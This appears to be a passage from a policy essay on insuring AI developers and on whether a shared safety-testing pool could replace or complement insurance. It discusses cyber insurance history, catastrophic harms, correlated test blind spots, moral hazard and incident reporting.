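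> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and 300 developer-years ÷ 5 developers = 60 years

Today's models will be long gone by then. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that data on AI incidents loses its value within months.

Insurers can sell cover without good records, as they did for cyber risks, but this may not improve safety. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then offer discounts to customers who took them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that the market grew but did little to make computer systems safer.

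They say one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's because companies kept many attacks secret and attackers changed their methods. They add that a surge in ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020 and led to large price rises.

Insurers also had trouble seeing how well customers protected themselves. Most relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that its staff needed a second proof of identity to log in, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry, so improving security didn't lower a company's premium.

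Trout defends the insurers' overall pricing. Cyber insurance has been steadily profitable except in 2020 and 2021, and Trout blames the pandemic for those two years. This record shows that insurers charged enough in total, but Trout accepts that it is weak evidence of whether they charged each customer correctly. The two sides largely agree on that point.

Schwarcz and Wolff disagree more with Trout about whether rough prices are useful. They think such prices lead companies to conclude that safety doesn't pay. Trout replies that a premium based on size still makes a risky business more expensive to expand, which matters in an industry that may be growing too fast. Insurers can also refuse to cover customers who skip basic precautions, and many now require two-factor authentication.

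Nuclear power is Trout's best example of pricing without much data. By the 1970s, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A later study found this roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000 years. The insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants, so they could estimate the danger without waiting for accidents.

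A testing pool could give AI insurers similar knowledge. The pool can set its own fees without a record of losses because it knows what its staff and chips cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers use test scores as a partial substitute for claims data. But insurers can't set a price from a score alone, because nobody knows how to turn Beam's refusal rate, for example, into a yearly chance of an attack.

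In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) want regulators to require audits, tests and reports of AI harms now, without waiting for insurers to work this out. They point out that the government didn't pass a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting on cyber insurance. California has moved faster on AI. They explain that its SB 53 requires large developers to report their models' risks and safeguards, whereas an earlier bill that the governor vetoed had focused on making developers liable for harm.

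### Harms too large to compensate

An essay in Noema magazine describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. Even at $1 million per death, the damages would reach $1 trillion. According to Trout, American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, the money they keep beyond what they expect to pay out. The essay adds that after human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

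Private insurance runs out long before that. Trout estimates that insurers could offer one company at most about $20 billion, and considers which AI developers could pay a court judgment of that size. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge on their 2025 finances, because investors might have rescued or abandoned them.

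Trout had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem and was surprised by this result. Trout now doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Other pressures seem stronger, including the race for customers, overconfident founders, and rivals' ability to copy the results of safety research without paying for it.

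That weakens the case for making the largest developers buy insurance just so they can pay their debts, but not the case for testing them. A compulsory test deals with the race directly, because no developer can gain a few weeks on its rivals by skipping it. The argument about unpaid debts still applies to the thirty-person firm.

A government could cover the losses that private insurers can't, but CSIS doubts that the system used for nuclear accidents would transfer easily to AI. There are few reactors, their locations are known, and one regulator oversees them. A nuclear accident also happens at one reactor, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. Officials would struggle to decide whether these losses counted as one disaster and who should pay first.

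A testing pool has its clearest advantage over insurance against large disasters, because compensation becomes less useful as a disaster grows and finding the danger before release becomes more valuable. A test that can detect a model's ability to help make a virus is worth having whether the virus would have killed ten people or ten million.

### Tests that miss the same danger in every model

If all developers use one pool, though, they also share its mistakes. Suppose ten models have the same hidden danger because their developers adapted them from the same open-weight model, and a good test has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If ten separate teams each test one model and their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss the danger is about one in 10 million. At least one team will almost certainly find it and can warn the rest. If a single pool gives all ten models the same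 test, the chance that it misses the danger in all of them is 20 percent.

The average number of misses is two in both cases, but separate teams' misses are scattered, while one pool's misses come all together or not at all. Linked losses are dangerous for insurers for the same reason, and adding members doesn't help.

Real testers are less independent than the ten imaginary teams, because they read the same research and often use the same tasks. The whole field may already share some blind spots. A large group of agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, but most attempts to provoke bad behaviour involve one AI agent at a time, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper estimates that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on what goes wrong when many agents interact.

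Insurers also struggle to foresee new kinds of disaster. Trout finds that they usually price a danger fairly well once they have thought of it, even if they can't measure it accurately. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 reasonably well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not considered long closures and suffered heavy losses. Few insurers had thought about terrorism on the scale of the September 2001 attacks before they happened. Trout adds that governments and markets didn't foresee these events either, and recommends paying people simply to look for new kinds of disaster.

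A pool can reduce the danger cheaply by sending a few models to an outside team that writes its own tasks. In the example, suppose two of the ten models go to such a team as well. The chance that the outsiders miss the danger in both is 4 percent if the two results are independent. The chance that everyone misses it then falls from 20 percent to less than 1 percent:

> 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

The second opinion requires only two extra tests because the models share the danger, and finding it in one reveals it in all of them. This works only if the outsiders think differently from the pool's own staff, so a pool that hired its former staff would gain much less.

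Supporters of a single pool can fairly say that there aren't enough virologists for ten separate teams, and that ten weak tests might be worse than one good one. Common tests also let people compare models. The pool could keep a common set of tests and spend perhaps a tenth of its budget on outsiders. Its reports should also list the dangers nobody looked for.

### Whether free tests make developers careless

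A developer that can get a free test may stop running its own. Whether this harms the public depends on how good the developer's tests were. Suppose the pool finds 80 percent of all dangers, including 80 percent of those the developer misses. The next table shows the share of dangers that neither finds.

| Developer's own tests find | No pool | Joins and keeps its own tests | Joins and drops its own tests |
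|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% of dangers | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| 90% of dangers | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The thirty-person firm has no biological testing to drop, so the pool can only help. A developer with mediocre tests becomes safer by using the pool even if it drops its own tests, though much less so than if it kept them. The danger doubles only when a developer with excellent tests drops them. Free tests are therefore riskiest for the leading laboratories, which also need them least.

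Research is mixed on whether insurance makes people less careful. Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard among American drivers after they bought insurance. But people who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more. In another study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. Insurance sometimes seems to have made frequent small pollution spills worse, but it appears to reduce catastrophic ones.

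Trout argues that insurers work hardest when a mistake would be expensive. They pay special attention to policies above about $100 million, and insurers that specialise in one industry or are owned by their customers do best. The worst arrangement is a national compensation fund financed by a flat tax, such as the American fund for oil spills. It pays victims but charges careful and careless companies the same rate.

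A testing pool with a flat levy looks a little like that fund, but it pays no damages. A careless member still faces its own lawsuits and still has to publish a bad result. Members are therefore tempted to save money on testing, but this temptation is weaker than the temptation to take risks at an insurer's expense.

None of these studies concerns free safety tests, so a pool would have to collect its own evidence. It could require each applicant to report how much it spent on testing in the previous two years, how many people did the work and what they found. If developers spent less after joining, while similar developers outside the pool kept their spending steady, moral hazard would be a likely cause. The pool should also record how many serious problems each model has when it arrives. If members' models begin to arrive with more problems that an ordinary in-house test would have caught,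 their developers have probably started leaving that testing to the pool.

Comparing members with outsiders could mislead, since careful developers are more likely to join. A pool with too many applicants could avoid this by choosing the first members by lottery and admitting the others a year later. But the groups would be small. If 15 developers joined at once and 15 waited, and a company's spending typically differed from the average by half, the comparison could reliably detect only a fall in spending of about half. Detecting smaller changes would take several years of data or detailed interviews with the developers' testing staff.

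In the meantime, the pool can discourage carelessness. It could require large developers to submit their own test results before it begins testing, and to pay for a second round if it finds something they should have caught. Small developers could submit whatever results they have.

### What testing pools can still borrow from insurance

Anaesthetists in the United States show how a profession can learn from shared records. After their insurance premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, their professional society and its members' insurers pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong and wrote new standards of care. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that doctors who followed the standards paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain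 damage fell from 56 to 32 percent. Better equipment and training may explain part of the improvement, but many experts give the project much of the credit.

The project needed common standards and honest records of failure, not independent losses or accurate prices for each doctor. A testing pool could use the same standards and records. If every member reported incidents in the same form, the pool could see that three models had failed in the same way and warn the other members.

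*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI companies should find it easier to share data than victims of cyberattacks do, since knowing how often a model invents facts doesn't help an attacker. That holds for ordinary mistakes, but records of biological misuse would need the same protection as the pool's test questions. The paper accepts that developers won't voluntarily report near misses that could embarrass them, so some reporting would have to be compulsory. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at NIST, modelled on the system pilots use to report mistakes.

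Insurance also provides a payer who wants to know the truth, within limits. An insurer loses money when a customer owes damages, not whenever the customer causes harm. Trout considers this gap the most serious way insurance can fail, because an insurer can sometimes save more by hiring lawyers than by preventing accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed accounts of an attack in case the victims' lawyers obtain them.

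Trout's remedy is to make developers liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful, so that they would save less by hiding a mistake. A testing pool should also prevent insurers that pay for the tests from editing the reports, and its testers' duty to tell a regulator about serious dangers should apply even when a finding might help someone sue.
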